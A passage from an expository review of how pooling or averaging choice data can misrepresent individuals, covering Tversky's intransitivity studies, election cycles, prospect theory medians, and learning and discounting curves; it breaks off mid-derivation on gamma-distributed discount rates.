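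Several early experiments, including May's, found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, therefore tried to create conditions that would produce violations. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. At each step the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences and choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the series, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Anyone who did so would violate transitivity somewhere along the series.

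Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each participant chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs. One participant chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.75 gamble 75 percent of the time, and chose the gamble with the larger prize 85, 80 and 85 percent of the time at the next three steps. But the same person chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15 percent of the time. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. When he explained transitivity to them afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

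In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky screened 36 students, kept 15, and had each of them choose three times between the applicants in each pair. About 31 percent of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle in a student's majority choices, compared with about 20 percent expected if weak stochastic transitivity held.

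Differences between people cannot explain these results, because Tversky analysed each participant separately. But he counted a person as preferring whichever option they chose more than half the time, and he held that inconsistency alone could not explain violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Jim's adviser shows that it can, if the inconsistency consists of switching between rankings.

### The reanalysis and its critics

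Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's data. The participant described above chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 one 70 percent of the time, the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 one 60 percent of the time, and the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85 percent of the time. These proportions sum to 2.15, over the limit of 2. This person exceeded the limits in six of the ten sets of three gambles, but with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily have produced the excess (p = 0.34). Six of the eight participants fell outside the limits, but Regenwetter and colleagues judged only one violation statistically significant, with another close to the threshold. They noted that Tversky had picked these eight because they seemed prone to intransitivity.

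The evidence had already looked weaker by Tversky's own standard. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne repeated his test of weak stochastic transitivity with the correct statistical distribution and found one significant violation instead of five. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over twenty years and fewer than 25 citations of Iverson and Falmagne's correction.

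They then ran a new experiment with 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, without screening anyone. The participants chose between pairs of gambles from three sets: Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, gambles with the same average payoff, and gambles for prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each participant made 20 choices per pair. Of the 54 tests, two found significant violations, both by the same person. A 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce two or three by chance. In simulations with the same number of choices, the test detected about 77 percent of the violations built into the data, so a weak test alone doesn't explain why the experiment found so few.

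Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 pooled data sets from earlier studies, including May's. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, again about as many as chance would produce. They gave this result less weight because in some studies a participant's answers to different pairs may have influenced one another.

Birnbaum agreed that the case against transitivity was weak and that weak stochastic transitivity was the wrong test. But he objected that the triangle inequality still relies on a separate percentage for each pair, although the original records show which choices a person made together in each round. Participant 4 in the new experiment illustrates the difference. With the gambles labelled A to E from the smallest prize to the largest, this person chose C over B 80 percent of the time, D over C 85 percent and E over D 90 percent, but E over B only 20 percent.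 These percentages did not significantly violate the triangle inequality, but Birnbaum checked each round and found the complete cycle in 12 of the 20. If the choices were independent and came from a mixture of rankings, a given round would contain this cycle at most 32 percent of the time. He did not treat the case as settled, because four gambles can be selected from five in five ways, and an unusual result in one of them is less surprising.

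He also questioned the assumption that a person's repeated choices are independent draws from one unchanging mixture. For 15 of the 18 participants, rounds further apart in time tended to resemble each other less, as they would if preferences drifted during the experiment. Birnbaum developed this argument in a follow-up paper. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected that his tests of independence had unknown false-alarm rates and that the results did not replicate within the same participants.

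Birnbaum is right about the percentages however the argument over independence is settled, because people with cyclic preferences can produce exactly the same table as people with consistent ones. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledged that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data, but preferred transitive rankings as the simpler explanation. Birnbaum's own method estimates how often people make mistakes from how often they contradict themselves within a round, and its results support Regenwetter and colleagues' position on the main question. In an earlier experiment with 327 participants, Birnbaum and a colleague estimated that about 1 percent were truly intransitive on one set of three gambles.

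Some later studies did find cycles. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, fitted a model to each individual in six replications of Tversky's task and reported that many violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicted. A mixture of rankings could still produce those violations, but it would not explain why they went in the predicted direction. Butler and Pogrebna also found evidence of intransitivity, in an experiment that drew on a paradox in which three lotteries form a loop, each more likely than not to pay more than the next. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, reports that Birnbaum's analysis of the complete choice patterns in that experiment generally supported their evidence. Some people therefore probably have cyclic preferences over specially designed options, though it seems unlikely that most people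 do in Tversky's task.

The choice of test also matters for research that builds on these classifications. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) re-examined a brain-imaging study that had scored participants on an index of intransitivity. Brown and colleagues argued that the index was not based on a quantitative model of choice, and they reclassified the participants with established tests. A study can link brain activity to intransitivity only if it correctly identifies which participants are intransitive.

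### When trials differ within an experiment

A researcher can also get a misleading result by combining different kinds of trial. In 2016 Tsetsos and colleagues reported in *PNAS* that participants in a perceptual task departed from rational choice theory, because their estimate of one option's value depended on which other options were present. The researchers cited violations of weak stochastic transitivity and a "frequent winner" effect, a bias towards options that come out ahead more often in the comparisons within a trial. Davis-Stober and colleagues objected that the findings could be an artefact of combining different types of trial. They suggested that a model in which each option's value does not depend on the others might explain the data.

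In *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) accepted that aggregation was potentially important, but they called their critics' analysis misleading and presented further evidence for the original findings. Violations of weak stochastic transitivity cannot show which side is right. The adviser's totals violate the condition even though the distance from her classroom to the library does not depend on what else Jim offers. A better check is to analyse each participant separately within a single type of trial, which experimenters can do because they know the type of each trial. If a cycle disappears, combining the trials created it, and if it remains, the critics need another explanation.

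### Why elections rarely cycle

If majority cycles were common, they would be a serious obstacle to treating a population as one chooser. Theorists long expected them to be common, largely because of the impartial culture model, in which each voter is equally likely to have any ranking. With three voters and three candidates, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6 percent) produce a cycle. The figure rises toward about 9 percent as the electorate grows, and is higher with more candidates.

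In *Behavioural social choice*, however, Regenwetter and colleagues found no cycles in real ballots from the American Psychological Association's eight presidential elections from 1998 to 2005. Each election had five candidates and roughly 20,000 voters, who could rank as many candidates as they wished. The researchers then drew 10,000 random samples from each set of ballots to see whether small changes in turnout or counting could create a cycle, and found almost none. It made no difference whether they treated unranked candidates as tied for last place or assumed nothing about them. Earlier work by members of the same team had found virtually no cycles in other survey and ballot data.

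The impartial culture overpredicts cycles because it assumes the underlying population is exactly tied on every pair of candidates. Chance then decides each majority, however many people vote, and sometimes the majorities form a cycle. Even a slight lean removes most of this effect in a large electorate. If 51 percent of the population prefers A to B, a random sample of 20,000 voters will show a majority for B only about 0.2 percent of the time. A large election is therefore unlikely to produce a cycle unless the population's own majorities are cyclic or very close to tied.

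Some agreement among voters can rule out a cycle. Suppose nobody ranks B last, perhaps because B is a compromise candidate. Anyone who prefers A to B must then rank C last, and so also prefers A to C. If a majority prefers A to B, that same majority prefers A to C, so there cannot be a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The same reasoning with A and C exchanged rules out the opposite cycle. The Condorcet example doesn't meet this condition, because each option comes last for one of the groups. Thousands of voters will hardly ever agree this completely, but Regenwetter and colleagues report that weaker conditions held, or nearly held, in the survey and ballot data they examined.

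This is a good defence of using majority rule to summarise what an electorate prefers, but a weaker one of attributing the majority's ranking to individual voters, because two majorities of 60 percent may have only 20 percent of the electorate in common.

Laboratory data also lack much of the protection that large elections have. Experimenters often choose gambles that are hard to decide between, which pushes choice shares towards one half, and they recruit dozens of participants instead of thousands. If 51 percent of the population prefers A to B, a random sample of 21 people will show a majority for B about 46 percent of the time.

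## Testing theories of individual choice on majorities and medians

Psychologists have also used majority choices to build and test theories of how individuals decide. The best-known case is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 as an alternative to expected utility theory and revised in 1992. In the 1979 paper they argued mainly from what most people chose in each problem, and in the 1992 paper they also summarised their participants by median, or middle, values.

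### Prospect theory and the choices behind it

Prospect theory changes expected utility theory in two ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of by their total wealth. They also multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. Each extra dollar matters less as a gain or loss grows (diminishing sensitivity), and losses matter more than equal gains (loss aversion). People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones.

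In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky based their case on hypothetical problems they gave to students and university staff. One pair of problems, with prizes in Israeli pounds, adapts an example by the economist Maurice Allais.

| Problem | First option | Second option | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | B: 2,400 for certain | B (82%) |
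| 2 | C: 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | D: 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | C (83%) |

If *u* is utility and *u*(0) = 0, someone who maximises expected utility and prefers B must have *u*(2,400) > 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.66*u*(2,400), which simplifies to 0.34*u*(2,400) > 0.33*u*(2,500). Preferring C requires the reverse inequality, so no utilities can produce both choices. Prospect theory can explain them, because an extra 1 percent risk of getting nothing matters more when the alternative is certain than when both options will probably pay nothing.

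These shares allow anywhere from 65 to 99 percent of people to violate expected utility theory. Kahneman and Tversky also checked individual answers and reported that 61 percent of respondents chose both B and C. That is slightly too low if the same people answered both problems, since at least 82 + 83 − 100 = 65 percent must then have chosen both. Perhaps some people answered only one. Most respondents still violated the theory on this pair, and Kahneman and Tversky reported that more than half did so on each of the similar pairs. This is good evidence about each effect separately, but it doesn't establish how many people show all of them.

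### Twelve effects in one person

Regenwetter and colleagues calculated the possible range for twelve pairs of problems from the 1979 paper. They counted a person as showing an effect if that person made the majority's choice in both problems or in neither. Four of the pairs follow.

| Effect | Majority choice in one problem | Majority choice in the other | People who could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
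| Allais paradox | 2,400 for certain (82%) | 33% chance of 2,500 (83%) | 65–99% |
| Simpler Allais paradox | 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000 (80%) | 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000 (65%) | 45–85% |
| Tiny chances | 90% chance of 3,000 over a 45% chance of 6,000 (86%) | 0.1% chance of 6,000 over a 0.2% chance of 3,000 (73%) | 59–87% |
| Reflection, where preferences reverse when gains become losses | 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000 (80%) | 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000 (92%) | 72–88% |

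The share of people who show all twelve effects can't exceed the lowest of the twelve upper limits. Regenwetter and colleagues put that limit at 77 percent, but their figure appears to be a mistake. It comes from another reflection pair, with majorities of 65 and 58 percent. If 58 percent of people make both majority choices and 35 percent make neither, 93 percent show the effect. With that row corrected, the lowest upper limit is 85 percent. At most 58 percent of people could have sided with the majority in every problem, which is a stricter test.

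At the other extreme, possibly nobody shows all twelve effects. Even if each effect were as common as the shares allow, between 1 and 15 percent of people would not show it, depending on the effect. Over the twelve effects, these percentages add up to more than 100, so if they represent mostly different people, everyone could fail to show at least one effect. The correction does not change this result.

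These are limits on what is possible, and the true overlap has to be measured. Regenwetter and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Erev and colleagues tested for fourteen effects and recorded which individuals showed them. Only 33 percent showed the study's version of the Allais paradox, and many of the correlations between effects were close to zero. If the fourteen effects were independent, about 7 people in 10,000 would show them all. That number is less damaging than it sounds, because any combination of fourteen independent features is rare when each is present in about 60 percent of people. Someone who showed thirteen of the fourteen effects would also count as an exception.

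### Errors that look like exceptions

David Kellen objected in a commentary that some apparent exceptions may just be mistakes. His example was TAX, a rival to prospect theory. Birnbaum had compared one version of TAX with majority choices in ten problems, and in each one a majority of between 57 and 94 percent chose as the model predicted. Regenwetter and colleagues had concluded that at most 57 percent of people could fit the model on all ten.

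Kellen supposed that everyone has a 30 percent chance of picking the option they like less. If a fraction *q* of people truly prefer the predicted option, the share who choose it is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*). Setting this equal to 0.57 gives *q* = 0.675, or about 68 percent. In their reply, Regenwetter and colleagues accepted the calculation but called it one-sided, because an error rate of 70 percent would bring the figure down to about a third. This is a poor answer because people who pick the option they like less 70 percent of the time are not making errors in any ordinary sense, and nobody could learn their preferences from their choices.

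Kellen's example has a different weakness. If everyone erred 30 percent of the time on every problem, no option could get more than 70 percent of the choices, yet three of the ten majorities were 73, 74 and 94 percent. The highest error rate that could apply to all ten problems is 6 percent, and correcting for it would raise the 57 percent only to 58. The correction to 68 percent is therefore right only if people make many more mistakes on some problems than on others. That is plausible, since some choices are harder, but an experimenter would have to measure the error rates.

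Errors matter much more when a person has to make every predicted choice in a long series. If everyone held all the preferences that a theory predicts for ten problems but erred 10 percent of the time, only 35 percent would make all ten predicted choices. Finding that few people do so is therefore weak evidence that few people have those preferences.

An experiment in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) shows how hard the two explanations are to tell apart. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a pair of problems like Allais's, with payments that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The majorities were 68 and 77 percent, and 53 percent of the managers made both majority choices, which violates expected utility theory. So 8 percent violated the theory in the opposite direction, and 39 percent made choices that fit it. But the results would look much the same if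 all the managers had the same preferences, which violate the theory, and 32 percent chose by mistake on the first problem and 23 percent on the second. If the mistakes were independent, 0.68 × 0.77, or about 52 percent, would make both majority choices, close to the observed 53 percent. The data therefore fit both a population in which about four in ten people obey expected utility theory and one in which nobody does. Asking the same managers again would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

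Regenwetter and colleagues accept that majority choices are informative when everyone shares a preference and departs from it only through errors. A researcher who relies on majorities assumes this.

### The fourfold pattern

Tversky and Kahneman's main experiment in 1992 did collect many choices from each person. Over three one-hour sessions, 25 graduate students chose between gambles and a series of sure amounts, which gave a cash value for each of 56 gambles. A choice counted as risk seeking if the person valued the gamble above its average payoff, and as risk averse if below. The results formed what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern.

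| | Probability of 10% or less | Probability of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Risk seeking (78% of choices) | Risk averse (88%) |
| Losses | Risk averse (80%) | Risk seeking (87%) |

The pattern would explain why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. Regenwetter and colleagues asked how many people it would describe if these percentages were shares of people who consistently behaved in each way. At most 78 percent could fit all four cells, since only that many fit the first. The exceptions to the four cells are 22, 12, 20 and 13 percent. If no one were an exception to more than one cell, the exceptions would total 67 percent, leaving 33 percent who show the whole pattern. If the four tendencies were independent, 48 percent would show it.

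The percentages, however, are shares of choices. Tversky and Kahneman also published figures for each participant, and 22 of the 25 leaned in the predicted direction in all four cells. That is 88 percent, above the supposed maximum of 78, because a person can lean towards risk on unlikely gains and still decline some of those gambles. Only Subject 21 fits the pattern on every choice, leaving out risk-neutral ones. "Most people show the fourfold pattern" is therefore true of this sample only if it refers to tendencies rather than consistent behaviour.

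Subject 9 did not have the tendency either. This person made risk-seeking choices for 16 percent of the unlikely gains and none of the likely ones, and for 80 percent of the unlikely losses and all of the likely ones. Subject 9 avoided risk for gains and took it for losses, with little regard for the odds. Predictions from the fourfold pattern would be wrong for about four in five of Subject 9's choices about unlikely events.

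The experiment also shows why a low correlation between two effects does not prove that few people show both. Across participants, attitudes to likely gains were almost unrelated to attitudes to unlikely losses, with an average correlation of 0.05, but nearly everyone was averse to risk in both cases. A correlation measures whether people who are more risk averse than others in one case are also more so in the other, so it can be close to zero when almost everyone is risk averse in both. Tversky and Kahneman thought that earlier researchers had underestimated the pattern partly because they overlooked this.

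### Five medians and seven invented people

The 1992 version of prospect theory describes a person with five numbers. The value of a gain *x* is *x*^α, and the value of a loss of the same size is −λ*x*^β. If α and β are below 1, sensitivity diminishes, and λ is the usual measure of loss aversion. The weight on a probability *p* of a gain is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

For losses, δ replaces γ. A value of 1 for γ or δ means the person weights probabilities correctly, and lower values mean more distortion. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the numbers separately for each participant and reported the medians, which were 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With the median γ, a 1 percent chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5 percent, and a 90 percent chance gets about 71 percent.

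Textbook graphs of prospect theory usually show the curves for these five medians as if they belonged to one typical person, but each median can come from a different person. In the experiment that produced the medians, Tversky and Kahneman also asked participants how much they would have to win on a coin toss to accept an equal chance of losing $100. The median answer was $202, whereas someone with all five median values would ask for about $274.

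Regenwetter and colleagues showed how much more people could differ. They invented seven people who all follow the theory's formulas and whose medians match the five published values. Their median answers to six questions about losses, including the coin toss, also match the published medians.

| Person | α | β | λ | γ | δ | Gain needed to risk losing $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.093 | 0.2 | 0.4 | $695 |
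| 2 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 9.67 | 1 | 0.9 | $145 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 4.11 | 0.61 | 0.1 | $202 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.681 | 0.1 | 0.69 | $269 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.264 | 1 | less than a cent |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 9.95 | 0.95 | 1 | $276 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.1 | $0.82 |
| Median | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.61 | 0.69 | $202 |

Each of the seven lacks at least one of the theory's main features. Loss aversion is supposed to mean a λ above 1, but persons 1, 4 and 5 have a λ below 1. Persons 2 and 7 weight every chance of a gain by its true probability, and person 6 nearly does. Person 3 prefers the gamble to the sure loss in every loss problem from the fourfold experiment, as Subject 9 nearly did. Person 7 has exactly the published λ of 2.25 but would accept an even chance of losing $100 or winning 82 cents, because a δ of 0.1 reduces the weight on an even chance of losing to about 0.2 percent.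 So we can't predict from λ alone how someone will treat a loss.

Nobody supposes that real people are as extreme as these seven invented ones. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates gave all 25 participants a weight below one half for an even chance, for both gains and losses. This rules out persons 2, 5, 6 and 7, who each have a γ or δ of exactly 1. The example still shows that medians permit such differences between people, which is a reason to publish the spread of each estimate as well. Regenwetter and colleagues say that Tversky and Kahneman should at least have reported the range of the middle half of participants.

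They also found that one of the published medians is impossible under the formulas. Participants named the amount *x* that made a coin toss between $20 and *x* as attractive as one between $50 and $120. The lower prize in the first toss is $30 less than in the second, so *x* must exceed $120 to compensate. If sensitivity to gains does not increase as gains grow, and γ is at most 1, the extra amount must be at least $30, so *x* must be at least $150. The median answer was $149. Taken literally, this means that at least half the participants violated the formulas, but a one-dollar shortfall is small enough to be an artefact of how the experimenters measured *x*.

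### When the pool fits a rival theory

Medians may summarise people who all follow the same theory. Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober go further in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences*, claiming that people who all follow one theory can appear as a group to follow a competing one.

For example, suppose that a third of shoppers always buy the cheaper of two laptops, a third the faster one and a third the lighter one, each ignoring the other two attributes. A researcher instead theorizes that shoppers compare the laptops on all three attributes and buy the one that is better on more of them. If one laptop is cheaper and faster and the other is lighter, two thirds of the shoppers buy the first, as the theory predicts. The same happens for every pair that differs on all three attributes, so the theory correctly predicts every majority even though no shopper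 chooses that way.

The researcher might also check how many individual choices the theory predicts correctly. If each laptop is equally likely to win on each attribute, one laptop wins on all three in a quarter of pairs, and everyone buys it. In the other three quarters, two thirds of the shoppers choose as the theory predicts. The theory is therefore right 75 percent of the time, both overall and for each shopper. The pattern of errors shows that the theory is wrong, because the shoppers who care about price depart from it always and only when the cheaper laptop is both slower and heavier.

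The priority heuristic is one theory that gained support from majority choices. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed it in 2006 as a description of how people choose between gambles without weighting anything. For gains, the chooser first compares the worst outcomes and takes the gamble with the better one if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. If not, the chooser compares the probabilities of the worst outcomes and takes the gamble with the smaller probability if they differ by at least ten percentage points. Otherwise, the chooser takes the gamble with the larger prize.

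The heuristic predicts the majority choice in both of Allais's problems. In the first, the worst outcomes are nothing and 2,400, so it selects the sure 2,400. In the second, both worst outcomes are nothing and their probabilities are nearly equal, at 67 and 66 percent, so it compares the prizes and selects the 2,500. It also matches the majorities in the simpler Allais pair and in the pair with tiny chances. Kahneman and Tversky explained these majorities by supposing that people value every outcome and weight every probability, so we cannot tell from the majorities which account describes the people who made the choices.

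Tversky's 1969 gambles, in which the prize falls and the chance of winning rises at each step, are a better test because the heuristic predicts that each person's choices among them will form a cycle. Gambles one or two steps apart differ by less than ten percentage points in the chance of winning, so someone who uses the heuristic takes the larger prize. Gambles three or four steps apart differ by more, so the same person takes the better chance. This person prefers the $5.00 gamble to the $4.50 one, the $4.50 gamble to the $4.00 one, and the $4.00 gamble to the $5.00 one. If they made those three choices every time, the sum in the triangle inequality would be 3, above the limit of 2 for any mixture of transitive rankings.

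The transitivity experiments therefore also test the priority heuristic on individuals. Only one of the 18 students in Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober's experiment significantly exceeded the limits. If most students had used the heuristic consistently, violations would have been common. Some people may still use it sometimes, or for other kinds of gamble, but these data are strong evidence against it as a general account of how individuals choose.

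Repeating a study of majorities would not have revealed the problem. Kahneman and Tversky also gave some of their problems to groups in Stockholm and Michigan, and the pattern of results was essentially the same as in Israel. This is good evidence that the majorities are stable, but the priority heuristic and prospect theory both predict that. Regenwetter and Robinson warn in *The construct-behavior gap revisited* (2019) that a successful replication can perpetuate a conclusion that never followed from the data. To separate the theories, a researcher needs several choices from the same person on problems where the theories' predictions differ.

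### A pooled conclusion that held up

Hertwig and Pleskac defend a more relaxed attitude to simplification. They point out that prospect theory, still the leading descriptive theory of risky choice, came from majority choices in a small set of carefully constructed problems. Kahneman and Tversky might never have proposed it if they had waited for a logically secure inference. This is a fair argument about where theories come from, but a weaker defence of testing them on majorities, because the priority heuristic passes much of the same test.

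Regenwetter and Robinson's main example is the gap between choices from description and choices from experience. They reanalysed three data sets on it without assuming that all participants had the same preferences. In the first study, from 2004, one group read descriptions of six problems and another group learned about the same problems by sampling. Each problem had two options and two versions, described and sampled, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible patterns of preference across the twelve versions. For each hypothesis about weighting, the researchers listed the patterns consistent with it and allowed different people to have different patterns from that list.

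They measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and researchers usually regard a value above 10 as strong evidence. The comparison model put no restrictions on the choice probabilities.

| Hypothesis about rare events | 2004 data | 2008 data | 2009 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same overweighting in both conditions | 0.00000001 | Not computed | 0.01 |
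| Overweighting in both, to different degrees | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Overweighting from description, underweighting from experience | About 300 | Over 100 | Over 10 |

Of the three hypotheses, the data supported only the reversal that early researchers had inferred from pooled choices, and the support was strong in all three studies. Separate analyses of description and experience did not allow strong conclusions about either.

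Hertwig and Pleskac welcomed the result but objected that Regenwetter and Robinson had used the true odds of each gamble instead of the odds that each participant had seen. In the first study, participants chose how many draws to take, and small samples often miss a rare event. If an outcome has a 5 percent chance and a participant draws 15 times, there is a 46 percent chance that it never appears. A participant who then ignores it seems to underweight it, but is treating the evidence reasonably. In the later studies, the experimenters got participants to draw more samples by raising the stakes or requiring 40 or 100 draws, and Hertwig and Pleskac attribute the smaller Bayes factors there to this change. Their explanation is uncertain because the later Bayes factors are given only as "over 100" and "over 10", so they could be as large as the one in the first study.

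The objection is sound, and it concerns what underweighting means more than whether the pooled conclusion was correct. People who learn from experience do choose as if rare events mattered less than their true odds warrant, even after the analysis allows for individual differences. Studies that instead use the frequencies each participant saw have had mixed results, so part of the apparent underweighting may come from the samples people happened to draw.

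## Averaged curves and pooled histories

Researchers also average quantities that change over time, such as how accurately people answer as they practise, or how much they value a payment as its date gets further away. The shape of the average curve can be misleading even when every point on it is correct. Pooled records of successive choices can mislead in a related way.

### Sudden learners, gradual average

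Suppose participants sort cards into two categories by a rule they have to discover. They guess and get half the answers right until they find the rule, then make no more mistakes. If a tenth of those still guessing find the rule on each trial, average accuracy after *n* trials is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ. That is 70 percent after five trials, 83 percent after ten and 94 percent after twenty. A second group would produce the same average curve if every participant learned gradually, closing a tenth of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy on each trial.

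*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes a 1950s warning by the psychologist William Estes that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. *Slow or sudden* traces similar warnings to the 1930s, but adds that most learning research still moved away from studying individuals, towards faster methods with small animals.

An analyst who has the individual records can tell the two groups apart by aligning the records at the trial on which each participant solved the problem. Sudden learners' accuracy then shows as a flat line at 50 percent, followed by a jump. *Component learning* reports this flat line in a series of experiments where people learned to sort items into two categories. *A fundamental property of all or none models* tested the same idea on seven experiments with children, adults and rats. The results largely supported sudden learning, though in some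 of the experiments accuracy was not flat before the last error.

In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined individual records from several standard conditioning experiments with pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice. They found that an animal typically switched abruptly from the untrained to the trained level of responding. Because the animals switched at different times, the group average rose smoothly. The researchers suggested that an animal starts to respond once it has enough evidence that, for example, food will follow a signal.

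Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, agreed that only individual records can reveal the true shape of the learning curve, but found a different shape. He gave 23 rats a signal followed by a food pellet, 20 times a day for 18 days, and counted how often they checked the food tray during the signal. The group average fitted an exponential learning curve almost perfectly. He then fitted a separate curve to each of 22 rats, using a formula that can describe either a gradual rise or a sudden step. Many rats started late but then improved fairly gradually. One typical rat took 75 trials to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, and an unusually late starter took 109.

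Some researchers align the animals' records at the trial where each animal's behaviour changed most, which produces a sharp jump in the average. This is weak evidence for sudden learning, because picking the largest change in each noisy record would produce some jump even if every animal learned gradually. The speed of learning also varies between experiments. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, most of the changes in 20 rodents took about 10 to 20 trials, and some happened almost from one trial to the next. A smooth average can therefore hide sudden learning, but it doesn't show that the individuals learned suddenly.

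### Which curves keep their shape

In 1956 Estes worked out which formulas keep their form when averaged across people. According to the textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a formula does so if every parameter in it either stands alone as a term or multiplies something that contains no other parameter, only the amount of practice, *x*. If each person's performance follows *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², with different values of *a*, *b* and *c*, the average curve has the same form, and its coefficients are the averages of the individual coefficients. The same holds for *y* = *a* log *x*. The formula *y* = *a* + *be*^(−*cx*) does not keep its form, because *c* multiplies *x* inside the exponent.

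To use the rule, a researcher must know, or at least guess, what formula individuals follow. Even when the average has the same form as the individual curves, it may not describe any participant. If half the participants improve along a straight line and the other half get worse at the same rate, the average is also a straight line, but it is flat.

### The power law of practice

People get faster at a task as they practise, with large gains early on and smaller ones later. For decades psychologists described this with a power law. If *N* is the number of trials, the two main candidates for a person's average response time are

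power: *α* + *βN*^(−*r*)

exponential: *α* + *βe*^(−*rN*)

In both formulas, *α* is the time the person approaches after long practice, *β* sets how much the person can improve, and *r* is the learning rate. An exponential learner removes the same proportion of the remaining delay on every trial. For a power-law learner, this proportion is *r*/*N*, so it shrinks as practice continues.

In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom averaged across participants in each of 15 data sets and found that the power function fitted better every time. Theorists then built this power law into their models of the mind. One influential theory explained it as a race between memories, in which each practice trial adds another memory and so shortens the winning time.

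Averaging over exponential learners can produce the same result. Everyone contributes to the early improvement, but the fast learners soon have little left to gain, so only the slow learners contribute later. The average's rate of improvement, relative to what is left to gain, therefore falls even though each individual's stays constant. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted curves to each participant separately in 17 data sets, on tasks such as mental arithmetic and visual search, and found that the exponential function fitted most participants better.

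In that comparison, the exponential function may have won because it is more flexible, or because a slow start in some people's learning put the power function at a disadvantage. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) addressed both possibilities by penalising flexibility and adding versions of each function that allow a delay before rapid learning begins. An exponential function won in 15 of the 17 data sets, usually in its delayed version. The power function won in the other two, both on mental arithmetic, and only in its delayed version.

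The choice of function can substantially change the estimated response times. For one participant in a motor-learning task, the exponential fit gave a response time of 6.3 seconds on the first trial and 1.71 seconds after extensive practice. The power fit gave 15.9 and 0.11 seconds, both of which Evans and colleagues considered implausible.

Exponential curves do not describe everyone either. Evans and colleagues also analysed a later data set on a difficult form of alphabet arithmetic, where 71 percent of the practice series contained a sharp transition. Their delayed exponential fit these data better than the other candidates did, but the fit was still inadequate because many participants occasionally went back to their old, slow method. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes four other tasks in which the group curves followed the power law well, but a smooth curve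 was the best description for only 14 to 22 percent of the participants. The rest improved in steps.

### Constant discounting, declining average

The same arithmetic affects research on patience. Someone who discounts exponentially multiplies the value of a payment by the same factor for each year of delay. Someone with present bias is more impatient about a delay that starts now than about an equal delay that starts later. They may plan to wait for a larger payment, then change their mind when the smaller one becomes available.

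Suppose one person has a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and another has one of 0.5. Both discount exponentially, but the average of their valuations of a delayed $100 does not fall exponentially with the delay.

| Years until payment | Patient person | Impatient person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $90 | $50 | $70 |
| 10 | $34.87 | $0.10 | $17.48 |
| 11 | $31.38 | $0.05 | $15.71 |

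The average valuation falls by 30% in the first year but by only 10% between years ten and eleven. By then the impatient person's valuation is so small that the average falls at almost the same rate as the patient person's.

With many people the average can take the exact form that economists use to describe present bias. Write *k* for a person's discount rate, so that a payment of 1 after *t* years is worth *e*^(−*kt*) to that person now. Suppose the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with shape *a* and scale *b*. The density of people at rate *k* is then *k*^(*a*−1)*e*^(−*k*/*b*), divided by the constant Γ(*a*)*b*^*a*. Multiplying by *e*^(−*kt*) changes the exponent from −*k*/*b* to −*k*(1/*b* + *t*). For any positive *c*, the integral of *k*^(*a*−1)*e*^(−*ck*) over all positive *k* is Γ(*a*)/*c*^*a*, so

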